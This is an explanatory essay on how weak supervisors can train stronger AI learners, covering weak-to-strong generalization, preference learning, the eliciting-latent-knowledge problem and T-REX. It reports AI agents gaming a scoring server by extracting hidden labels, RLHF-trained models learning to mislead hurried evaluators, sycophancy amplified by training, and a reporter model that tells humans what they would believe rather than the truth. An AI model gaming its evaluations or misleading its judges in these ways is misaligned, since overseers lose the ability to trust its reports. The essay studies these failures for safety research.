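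The bound is based on Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose that error means average squared distance from the truth, and that 0.12 of the teacher's 0.20 error follows patterns the student can represent, while the other 0.08 does not. A student that fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can will reproduce the first part and miss the second. If the student can also represent the truth exactly, its average squared distance is 0.08 from the teacher's labels and 0.12 from the truth. These add up to the teacher's 0.20, just as the squares on the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square on the longest side. The slack allows for departures from this ideal.

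The bound doesn't mean that any disagreement with the teacher is good, because a student that answered at random would have a large misfit but also a large slack. In Xu and colleagues' version, the slack depends on how far the student is from an average of all the teachers that could have produced it. The slack is zero when the student matches that average, because the student has then learned what those teachers have in common and dropped the quirks of the one that trained it. In a regression example, they prove that the slack shrinks to zero as the student grows, while the misfit stays above zero. Earlier versions of the bound left the slack largely unexplained and relied on a mathematical condition that ordinary classifiers violate.

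The slack also depends on how far the student is from the truth. An overseer can measure the misfit by comparing the two models' answers, but cannot tell without true labels whether the slack is small enough for the bound to guarantee any improvement.

A student can outperform its teacher without being larger. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the teacher and student are the same kind of linear formula and use the same training rule, with no penalty on large weights and no early stopping. The student's only advantage is that it trains on a limited number of labels. When there are fewer labels than weights, many formulas fit the labels perfectly, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest weights. That formula can't fully reproduce the teacher, and under the right conditions it loses more of the teacher's noise than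 of its knowledge. With too few labels, the student learns too little, and for some kinds of data, too many labels pass on the noise as well.

Zeinalpour and Najafi see the same pattern in a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025). In that study, adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain, even when the student was much larger than the teacher, so more labels are not always safer. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that a student given plain training on unlimited data would imitate its teacher perfectly, with zero recovery.

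A student that filters out some of its teacher's errors and keeps others may not learn best from the most accurate teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for squared error and a broad class of linear learners. Suppose the student can represent the truth, and one teacher has an error of 0.20, of which the student cannot represent 0.15. The student ends up with an error of 0.05. If it learns instead from a teacher with an error of 0.10, all of which it can represent, it ends up with an error of 0.10. By the same reasoning, a careful human labeler with one consistent misconception could do more damage than a careless one who makes random mistakes.

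Some methods try to remove bad labels before training the student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal state whether each label was right, and kept only the highest-scoring labels. The 13-billion-parameter student that had reached 74.7 per cent on unfiltered labels reached 80.9 on filtered ones, close to the 81.2 it reached on true labels. In mathematics, a teacher that solved about 4 per cent of a set of competition problems helped a student improve from 18.9 to 26.6 per cent, compared with 27.4 for true labels. The filter has to learn from true labels, though these can come from a related task, such as a different general-knowledge test. It worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

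### Nine Claude agents work on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better methods by themselves. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, which is similar to the task that had the worst results in 2023. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, both from the open Qwen family. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap.

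Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each could propose ideas, write code, train models and read what the others had found. The researchers removed the true labels from the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions to a server that returned the performance gap recovered. The best result was 0.97. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. In a run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human-tuned methods.

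Wen and colleagues describe several of the successful methods, which draw heavily on what was already in the student. One kept the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student grouped similar conversations, and scored 0.75. Another scored 0.78 by estimating how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example and combining that with the student's own initial leaning. A method that adjusted the student so that swapping the order of the two replies didn't change its verdict scored 0.93. Checking for this consistency is a useful way to test a judge without labels, although a consistent judge can still be wrong.

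The 0.97 may overstate how well the methods would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and in an extreme case one of them trained many versions that differed only in their random starting point, kept whichever scored best and used it to train the next generation. Luck on the test questions could have raised the score. Results on tasks that played no part in the search are better evidence. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The code result was still about twice the human-tuned one. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there.

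The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own production system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that estimates the teacher's errors, which had scored 0.78, so it is unclear how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's initial leanings was too crude, and say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which they were found.

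Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted true labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had foreseen the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

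Here the overseers caught the cheating because they could read the agents' code and knew what a legitimate method would look like. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than thinking of them would have. They expect both to become harder if agents keep optimising only for the score.

### Are human overseers like weak models?

Anyone who uses these experiments as a guide to human supervision assumes that a person's relation to a superhuman model would be roughly like the small model's relation to the large one. Burns and colleagues themselves point out two ways the comparison may be too favourable.

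Pretraining data already contains human-level answers. A GPT-4 student that learns to answer science questions from a GPT-2-level teacher has probably read many similar questions with good answers, but it won't have read any such examples for a task that no human can do well. The 2025 essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* infers that the method should at most roughly match the best performance in the pretraining data, which in many fields is the performance of the best people.

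In reply, Burns and colleagues offer an experiment in which the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students had learned from unlabelled images by a method called DINO. The students still did much better than AlexNet, so a student can learn the right categories without having seen anyone apply them in pretraining. But people recognise these categories easily, and the experiment does not show that a weak teacher can draw out an ability beyond any human's. The essay allows that a model's built-in tendencies might carry it some way past human performance, but there would then be no human example to keep those tendencies close to what people intended.

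The other difference is that human errors may be easier for a strong model to copy than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the errors of their small-model teachers, even though larger models have more capacity to learn them. But language models learn from human writing and are likely to be very good at predicting what people will say, including what they will get wrong. When Burns and colleagues varied the kind of errors in the labels, students improved less on their teachers if the errors were easier to imitate, although the confidence term could still help. They suggested testing the comparison directly, for instance by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

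Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the worst outcome in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, two years before these experiments. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by carrying out plans too complicated for people to follow. The system includes a model that predicts what a camera will show. Some plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. To predict that picture, the model must in some sense represent the tampering. People would like to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from what the model represents.

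People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases. The direct translator puts the model's picture of the situation into human terms and reports what is true. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers as long as people can follow what is happening. But when a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

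Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. Suppose that people label 1,000 training cases and get 10 wrong. The direct translator then matches 990 labels, but the human simulator can match all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. With perfect labels, both could match all 1,000, and the data would not determine which reporter training finds.

One hope is that penalizing complicated or slow reporters would favor those that translate what the model knows over those that simulate a person's reasoning from the video. Translating should take less work, since the model has already worked out what is going on. But Christiano and colleagues argue that translation may be harder if the model represents the world very differently from people. Another proposal, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers vary with the state of the model, on the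 theory that a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a human simulator could use the state as a source of randomness to pick among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without being any more honest.

If they had to handle a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter will most likely give the answer a person would have given, so an unexpected alarm deserves attention even if most reporters don't raise it. This method stops working if training rewards the reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

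These counterexamples show what could happen but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. The 2023 experiments show that real students do not simulate their teachers perfectly, since they correct many of their teachers' errors. The experiments do not show what happens when the student can easily predict a human teacher's beliefs, or when it has unlimited labels. The 2025 essay proposes limiting the teacher's total influence, so that each additional label counts for less and the student never has reason to copy its teacher exactly. Its author offers this as a clearer mathematical target but doubts that it makes superhuman performance more likely.

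### Nobody can see the gain without true labels

Even when the method works, the overseer knows no more than before. Suppose again that the teacher gets 60 questions in 100 right and the student gets 75, and that the overseer answers exactly as the teacher does. The overseer accepts 75 of the student's answers, 20 of which are wrong, and rejects the other 25, 20 of which are right. It therefore misses 80 per cent of the student's 25 errors, and it cannot tell that the student is more accurate than the teacher.

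Burns and colleagues could discover it because they had set aside true labels for testing. The Claude agents depended on such labels even more, since a score based on them guided every step of the search. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, all of which public tests could already measure.

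Analysing the models' answers cannot show whether learning from a given teacher reduces error, however many unlabelled examples there are. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the students' answers are the same, and only the correct answers differ. Learning from the same teacher raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other.

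A limited number of true labels can teach a student to say what is true rather than what people believe, and Li and Cai show that this number doesn't have to grow with the size of the student. An overseer might get the labels from slow expert work on a small sample, or by waiting to see how some of the student's predictions turn out, which takes a day for a weather forecast. Some of the labels have to cover questions that people would otherwise get wrong. On questions people can answer correctly by themselves, a student that has learned what people believe does just as well as one that has learned the truth.

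## How can people train skills they lack by judging results?

People can teach a learner to do something they cannot do themselves if they can tell a better attempt from a worse one. A judge only has to prefer a good attempt when the learner produces one, while a labeler has to supply an answer to every question. The same training also rewards work that only looks good to the judge, and when the judge is the only source of feedback, it is hard to tell that work from work that is actually good.

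### From choices to scores

Preference learning repeats three steps. First, the learner produces outputs, and people compare them in pairs and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then train a reward model to predict these choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the learner to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The updated learner then produces new outputs for people to compare. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

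The second step has to turn choices into numbers. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and predicts that a judge will prefer A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. If three delivery routes score 3, 2 and 1, the model predicts that judges will prefer the first to the second 73 per cent of the time, and the first to the third 88 per cent of the time. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

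Training adjusts the scores to lower the average of −log P over all the choices people made, where P is the probability the reward model gave to each choice. Suppose the model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, but the judge picked A. The model gave that choice a probability of 0.27, so the penalty is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Moving both scores to 1.5 raises the probability to 0.5 and cuts the penalty to 0.69. In practice, a neural network computes the scores from the outputs, so correcting one score also shifts the scores of similar outputs that nobody has compared.

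As in Goldberg's formulas, the judges' occasional mistakes tend to cancel out, but a preference that most of them share becomes part of the reward. The scores are also only relative. Adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction, so the reward model learns which output is better but not whether either is good enough.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. The judge watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose one, called them equal or said that they could not be compared. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The team fitted several reward models and mostly asked the judge about pairs on which these models disagreed.

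In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, from 900 human comparisons made in less than an hour. Anyone can see whether a robot has turned over in the air, but a person could hardly demonstrate a backflip by steering the robot's joints, and it is unclear how a programmer would write a formula that rewards one.

The judges passed on very little information. Each comparison had four possible answers, so 900 comparisons gave the learner at most 1,800 bits, the equivalent of 225 characters of plain text. The learner must have worked out when to bend and push through its own trials, using the judges' answers to guide its search.

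The researchers themselves gave the feedback on the backflip, and they judged the result by watching it. Other experiments offered a firmer test because the tasks had a true score, which the team hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced learners nearly as good as those trained on the true score. In the racing game Enduro, training on human judgments worked better than training on the game's own points with the same kind of algorithm. The judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game gave points only after the learner had passed it. But in the game Qbert, the learner trained on human feedback never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

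*Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported that a robot learned to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. The reward model had to take earlier movement into account, because a single instant does not show how many times the robot has turned. When the reward model scored each instant separately, the robot did not learn the double backflip.

Judges also have to keep judging as the learner changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, one learner in Pong, a table-tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. Its reward model was trained only on clips of early play, and it had learned only part of what the judges wanted.

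### Summaries that readers preferred to the originals

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language. They took posts from the website Reddit whose authors had added a short summary, and first trained a language model to imitate those summaries. Paid labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the team eventually released nearly 65,000 of these comparisons. In the last step, the learner earned

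reward = r − β·log(p / p₀)

for each summary, where r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the learner now gives the summary, and p₀ is the probability that the imitating model gave it. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the imitator. With a small β the learner can move far, and if it moves too far, people start to like its summaries less.

The labelers preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated people, the figure was 43 per cent. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. Some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length the labelers still preferred its summaries about 65 per cent of the time. They gave 45 per cent of its summaries the top mark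 for overall quality, compared with 23 per cent of the human ones.

The labelers' judgments therefore indicated that the learner had outperformed its demonstrators. But the demonstrators were forum users summarizing their own posts, and professional editors might have set a higher standard. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford to collect an equal amount of careful human writing to train the imitating model, so the comparison does not show that a model learns more from judgments than it would from good demonstrations.

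Overseers needed no special skill to check this learner, since anyone can read a post and see whether the summary matches it. But getting reliable judgments took effort, and in an earlier project labelers had preferred summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their judgments. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

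### Preferred is not the same as correct

Professional work is harder to judge than a summary of a forum post. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked experts in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average, to turn their own work into test tasks. A task took an expert about seven hours to complete on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled files, some made by a person and some by an AI model.

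Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, as good as or better than the human work in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. That figure includes ties, but the benchmark's public leaderboard also reports wins alone, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Newer models are considerably stronger, so the figure is now mainly of interest for how the experts judged.

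Experts liked Claude Opus 4.1 best, and it did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. They found GPT-5 the most accurate, and it did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect its layout raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Among other things, the prompt removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. An overseer who saw only the win rate could not tell how much of the gain came from fewer mistakes and how much from better formatting.

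The experts took more than an hour per comparison, and two of them agreed 71 per cent of the time. If each expert independently picks the generally preferred file with probability q, and there are no ties, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 0.71 then gives a q of about 0.82, so even a careful expert would pick the other file almost one time in five. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

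The experts in *GDPval* were evaluating finished models, but when training uses preferences like theirs as the reward, even a mild bias can grow. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that human judges were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs.

Suppose that two replies are equally good in every other way, and that judges choose the one that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry scores reproduce this rate if agreement adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. A learner that maximises Stiennon and colleagues' reward multiplies its initial odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), or about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree 98 per cent of the time, whereas one that exactly imitated the judges' choices would agree 60 per cent of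 the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in the preference data carries over into the reward and then into behaviour.

Something similar has happened in products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. In a marketplace scenario, all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured also became more common.

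### Do evaluators get worse at spotting errors?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the people who check what learners produce. They asked evaluators to judge a model's answers from before and after its preference training, and compared the verdicts with the ground truth.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to judge the answer, much less time than most people would need to read the whole passage. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The team sampled 250 questions per task, did not tell evaluators which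 model had produced an answer, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the models with three different rewards. For reading, one reward came from a model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers, and another from a model trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitates human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

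| Before → after training | Reading, reward from verdicts on answers | Reading, reward from chat preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' accuracy | 57.1% → 41.5% | 59.2% → 51.8% | 68.7% → 54.3% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first reading setup, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The team calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the increase.

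Carelessness does not explain the decline either. The evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task both times, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, up from 540). Error rates rose for 71 per cent of evaluators in the first reading setup, 76 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in programming.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had when the reward imitated human judgment. On programs, the evaluators' confidence better predicted whether they were right. In the reading task, they often said they were unsure, because the training had not made the explanations more convincing. Both cases used reinforcement learning,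 so the damage came mostly from what the reward measured.

### What an approval is worth

An overseer usually wants to know how likely an approved output is to be right. If p is the share of outputs that are right, t the share of right outputs that reviewers approve, and f the false positive rate, then

share of approved outputs that are right = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Assume that half of the outputs are right and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the right ones. With the false positive rates from the first reading setup, the result falls from 69 to 58 per cent:

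| Per 100 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong but approved | 20.5 | 32.6 |
| Total approved | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| Share of approved outputs that are right | 69% | 58% |

The model would be getting just as many answers right as before, but 12 more wrong ones would be approved. A manager who tracked only the approval rate would see it rise by 12 points and might conclude that the model had improved.

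Under the same assumptions, an approval multiplies the odds that an output is right by 0.9/0.41, or about 2.2, before training and by about 1.4 afterwards. The model would have to get 61 per cent of its answers right, up from 50, for an approved answer to be as likely to be right as before. A second reviewer would not fully make up the loss. Even if the two reviewers made independent mistakes, two approvals would multiply the odds by about 1.9, less than one approval did before training. Their mistakes would probably not be independent, because both would be reading the same convincing argument.

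The 90 per cent figure is too high. If half of the answers were right and evaluators approved 90 per cent of those, the evaluators' accuracy after training would have been about 62 per cent, but it was 41.5 per cent. They must also have rejected many right answers, so an approval was even weaker evidence that an answer was right than the table suggests.

### Was the training realistic?

The study covers only two tasks and models of about seven billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Passing two easy tests is a narrow stand-in for human approval, although it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). The evaluators also worked under time limits. People without a time limit had established the right answers in the reading task, so the passages were not beyond human understanding. The results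 therefore apply to hurried overseers, as many are in practice, and Wen and colleagues did not test how more time or more skilled evaluators would change them.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection. They found that the study's training code cut the passages off so early that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. When they reran the training with chat preferences as the reward, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

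They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50. The reward and accuracy rose together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary preference training has effects as large as those in the 2024 study. It is not conclusive, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. When they removed the full passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions must explain part of the difference. In the programming setup, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain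 that model.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since people with little time cannot check a long text either. But the published study does not mention this and presents the training as standard. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products that learned from their users' ratings, which differ from the verdicts of paid judges.

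The measurements of the 45 evaluators are still evidence that people can miss many more errors when a model has learned to sound right. The rerun shows that the same kind of training can also make a model more accurate when the reward model has the information needed to check an answer.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when judges lack such information. In its model, the learner knows everything about its situation, but the judge sees only some of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. The judge then compares two attempts by estimating how good each one was. Standard preference learning doesn't account for what the judge can't see, so it trains the learner to maximise the judge's estimate.

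For any way of behaving, the averages satisfy

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the judge rates attempts too high and too low. Suppose that the truly best behaviour has a true value of 8 and an underestimate of 1, so that it appears to be worth 7. Training will prefer a behaviour with a true value of only 6 if it appears to be worth more than 7. For that to happen, the overestimate minus the underestimate has to rise from −1 to more than 1. Either the judge now overrates the learner more, or the judge underrates it less.

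Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must happen whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, provided the same events always look the same to the judge. They call the first deceptive inflation, though it requires no intention to deceive. They call the second overjustification, meaning that the learner gives up real value to make its good work visible. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

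A more suspicious judge can stop a learner from hiding its errors but lead it to report its work in too much detail. Suppose a software assistant can try to install a package or skip it, and can also hide error messages. Let skipping be worth 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −4, because nobody will repair it. A judge who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a hidden failure values the log at −1. That is better than −2, so the assistant gains by hiding its errors. If the judge thinks the chance is 75 per cent, the empty log is worth −3, and the assistant does better by showing its errors. But if successful installations also leave an empty log, a suspicious judge will undervalue them too. The assistant may then fill the log with details that nobody wants to read, to prove that it did the work.

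Engineers can try to correct for what the judge could not see. Lang and colleagues built the judge's beliefs into the reward model in four small simulated cases. In three of them, the learner found the best behaviour where the standard method had not, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. The correction requires knowing what the judge believes, and sometimes even that is not enough. If two outcomes look identical to the judge, the judge's choices show only an average of their values, however many comparisons are made.

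It can help to show judges everything that happened in a sample of cases, which takes more work, and to use their judgments from partial information for the rest. Judges could also question the learner about what they cannot see, but they would need honest answers, and how to get those is the unsolved problem of the diamond in the vault.

### When judging keeps working

People can still check a learner trained on their judgments when they can see the quality they want. In the backflip example, a robot that appears to flip in the air generally has, so the learner can satisfy the judge only by doing the task. But even video can mislead judges. Lang and colleagues cite an early case in which judges misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

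Anyone who reads the original post can see when a summary of it makes a false statement. Judges can therefore catch these errors if they keep reading the posts, but they do so less reliably if they start to reward length or fluency instead. In the reading task, the evaluators had the evidence but not enough time to go through it, and the reward model could not see it at all. Training then favoured whatever the judges used in place of the evidence.

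An overseer can measure this loss by having reviewers judge outputs whose correctness is already known, both before and after training, and comparing the false positive rates. The approval rate alone can't measure it, because that rate rises whether the work has improved or only become more convincing.

The final check also has to be of a different kind from the one that supplied the reward. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote tests that weren't used in training but were simple, like those in the reward, and some wrong programs passed all of them. Those programs failed the benchmark's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

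## How can a learner infer a goal its demonstrators never reached?

Someone watching a beginner fail to park a car can usually see where the beginner wants it to go. A learner can sometimes infer a goal from poor attempts in the same way, and then pursue it with more skill than the demonstrators have. It must work out what a good attempt would be from a fixed set of attempts, all of which may be bad, whereas in preference learning people keep judging new outputs as the learner improves.

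### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. One common version assumes that a demonstrator chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^(c·Q(a)) / Σ e^(c·Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the most reward the demonstrator could still collect after taking action a, the sum covers every available action b, and c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. The method favours candidate rewards that make the demonstrator's actual choices most probable.

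Suppose a van driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed to vans, and so every morning takes a riverside road that is 5 kilometres longer. If c is 1 and each kilometre saved counts as one unit of reward, a driver who only wanted a short route would take the riverside road with probability 1/(1 + e^5), or 0.7 per cent. A driver who liked that road enough to go 6 kilometres out of the way for it would take it 73 per cent of the time. The method therefore infers that the driver likes the riverside road, and a learner that optimises the inferred reward also takes the longer route.

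Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that such learners usually fail to outperform their demonstrators because they look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly the best possible behaviour. Optimising that reward then leads back to something like the demonstrations. A lower c, which assumes that the demonstrators choose less reliably, lets the method treat more choices as mistakes, but the choices then reveal less about the goal. At c = 0, every reward explains them equally well.

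Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can outperform its demonstrator if someone also tells it which features of a situation are good and which are bad. The judges in Dawes's studies provided much the same information when they knew whether each variable counted for or against.

### Ranking poor attempts

Brown and colleagues' own method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), uses a ranking of the attempts from worst to best. The learned reward has to score better attempts above worse ones, but it doesn't have to give any of them a high score. If a driver's three routes measure 60, 55 and 50 kilometres and somebody ranks them in that order, a reward for short routes fits the ranking even though there is a 40-kilometre route that nobody drove.

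The team tested T-REX mainly on Atari games, using 12 recordings of play per game as demonstrations. A neural network scored each moment of play, and a recording's total was the sum of those scores. The team trained the network with the Bradley–Terry model to give higher-ranked recordings higher totals. Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, so for most games the team cut them into 6,000 pairs of short clips and labelled each pair by the ranking of the full recordings. They also blacked out the points and lives on the screen so that the network could not learn to read the game's score. A second program then played for 50 million frames, using reinforcement learning to maximise the network's score without further human input.

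The demonstrators in these tests were partly trained game-playing programs, and recordings of their play were ranked by the game's real score. In another experiment, paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, ranked the same recordings. They read a short description of the game's aim, watched two recordings side by side and chose the better one. Six raters judged each pair, and the most common answer was used.

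| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of raters' ranking | T-REX, raters' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

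With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. An imitation method trained on the same recordings scored below the average demonstration in every game. However, each T-REX figure is from the best of three training runs, judged by the real score, and an overseer without that score could not have identified the best run.

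The raters' ranking was 63 to 88 per cent accurate in every game but Enduro, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Accuracy does not predict the result very well, since T-REX did fine in Beam Rider at 63 per cent but did worse than the best demonstration in Pong at 80 per cent.

When T-REX learned from recordings of human novices, it beat the best of them in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice got 2,600 points. Those last two, like Hero, are maze games in which the player has to balance several aims.

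### Did the learner infer the goal?

A high score doesn't prove that the learner inferred its demonstrators' goal. In Pong, T-REX's reward model gave high reward to long games with no clear winner. All the demonstrators had lost, and presumably the better ones had lasted longer. T-REX counts as a success there because it lost by 2 points on average instead of 6. Christiano and colleagues' learner had earlier ended up in similar endless rallies.

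Qbert has the highest score relative to its demonstrations, but it is some of the weakest evidence that a learner can infer the demonstrators' goal. The learner found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which earns points and appears in none of the demonstrations, and it scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. But when Brown and colleagues compared the learned reward with the real score on games better than the demonstrations, the two did not match well, so the reward could not be used to reliably distinguish good games from mediocre ones.

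By contrast, the learned reward tracked the real score well beyond the demonstrated range in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. These five games are better evidence that a learner can infer a goal from a ranking of poor attempts.

Sometimes the learner infers only part of the goal. The simulated robot HalfCheetah should run forwards as fast as it can, but its worst set of demonstrations showed a kind of crawl that covered at most 12.5 units of distance. A robot trained on these demonstrations with T-REX learned to crawl faster and covered 46.9 units, while one trained on the true reward covered 199. The T-REX robot had inferred that distance matters, but kept its demonstrators' way of moving.

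### Making a ranking out of noise

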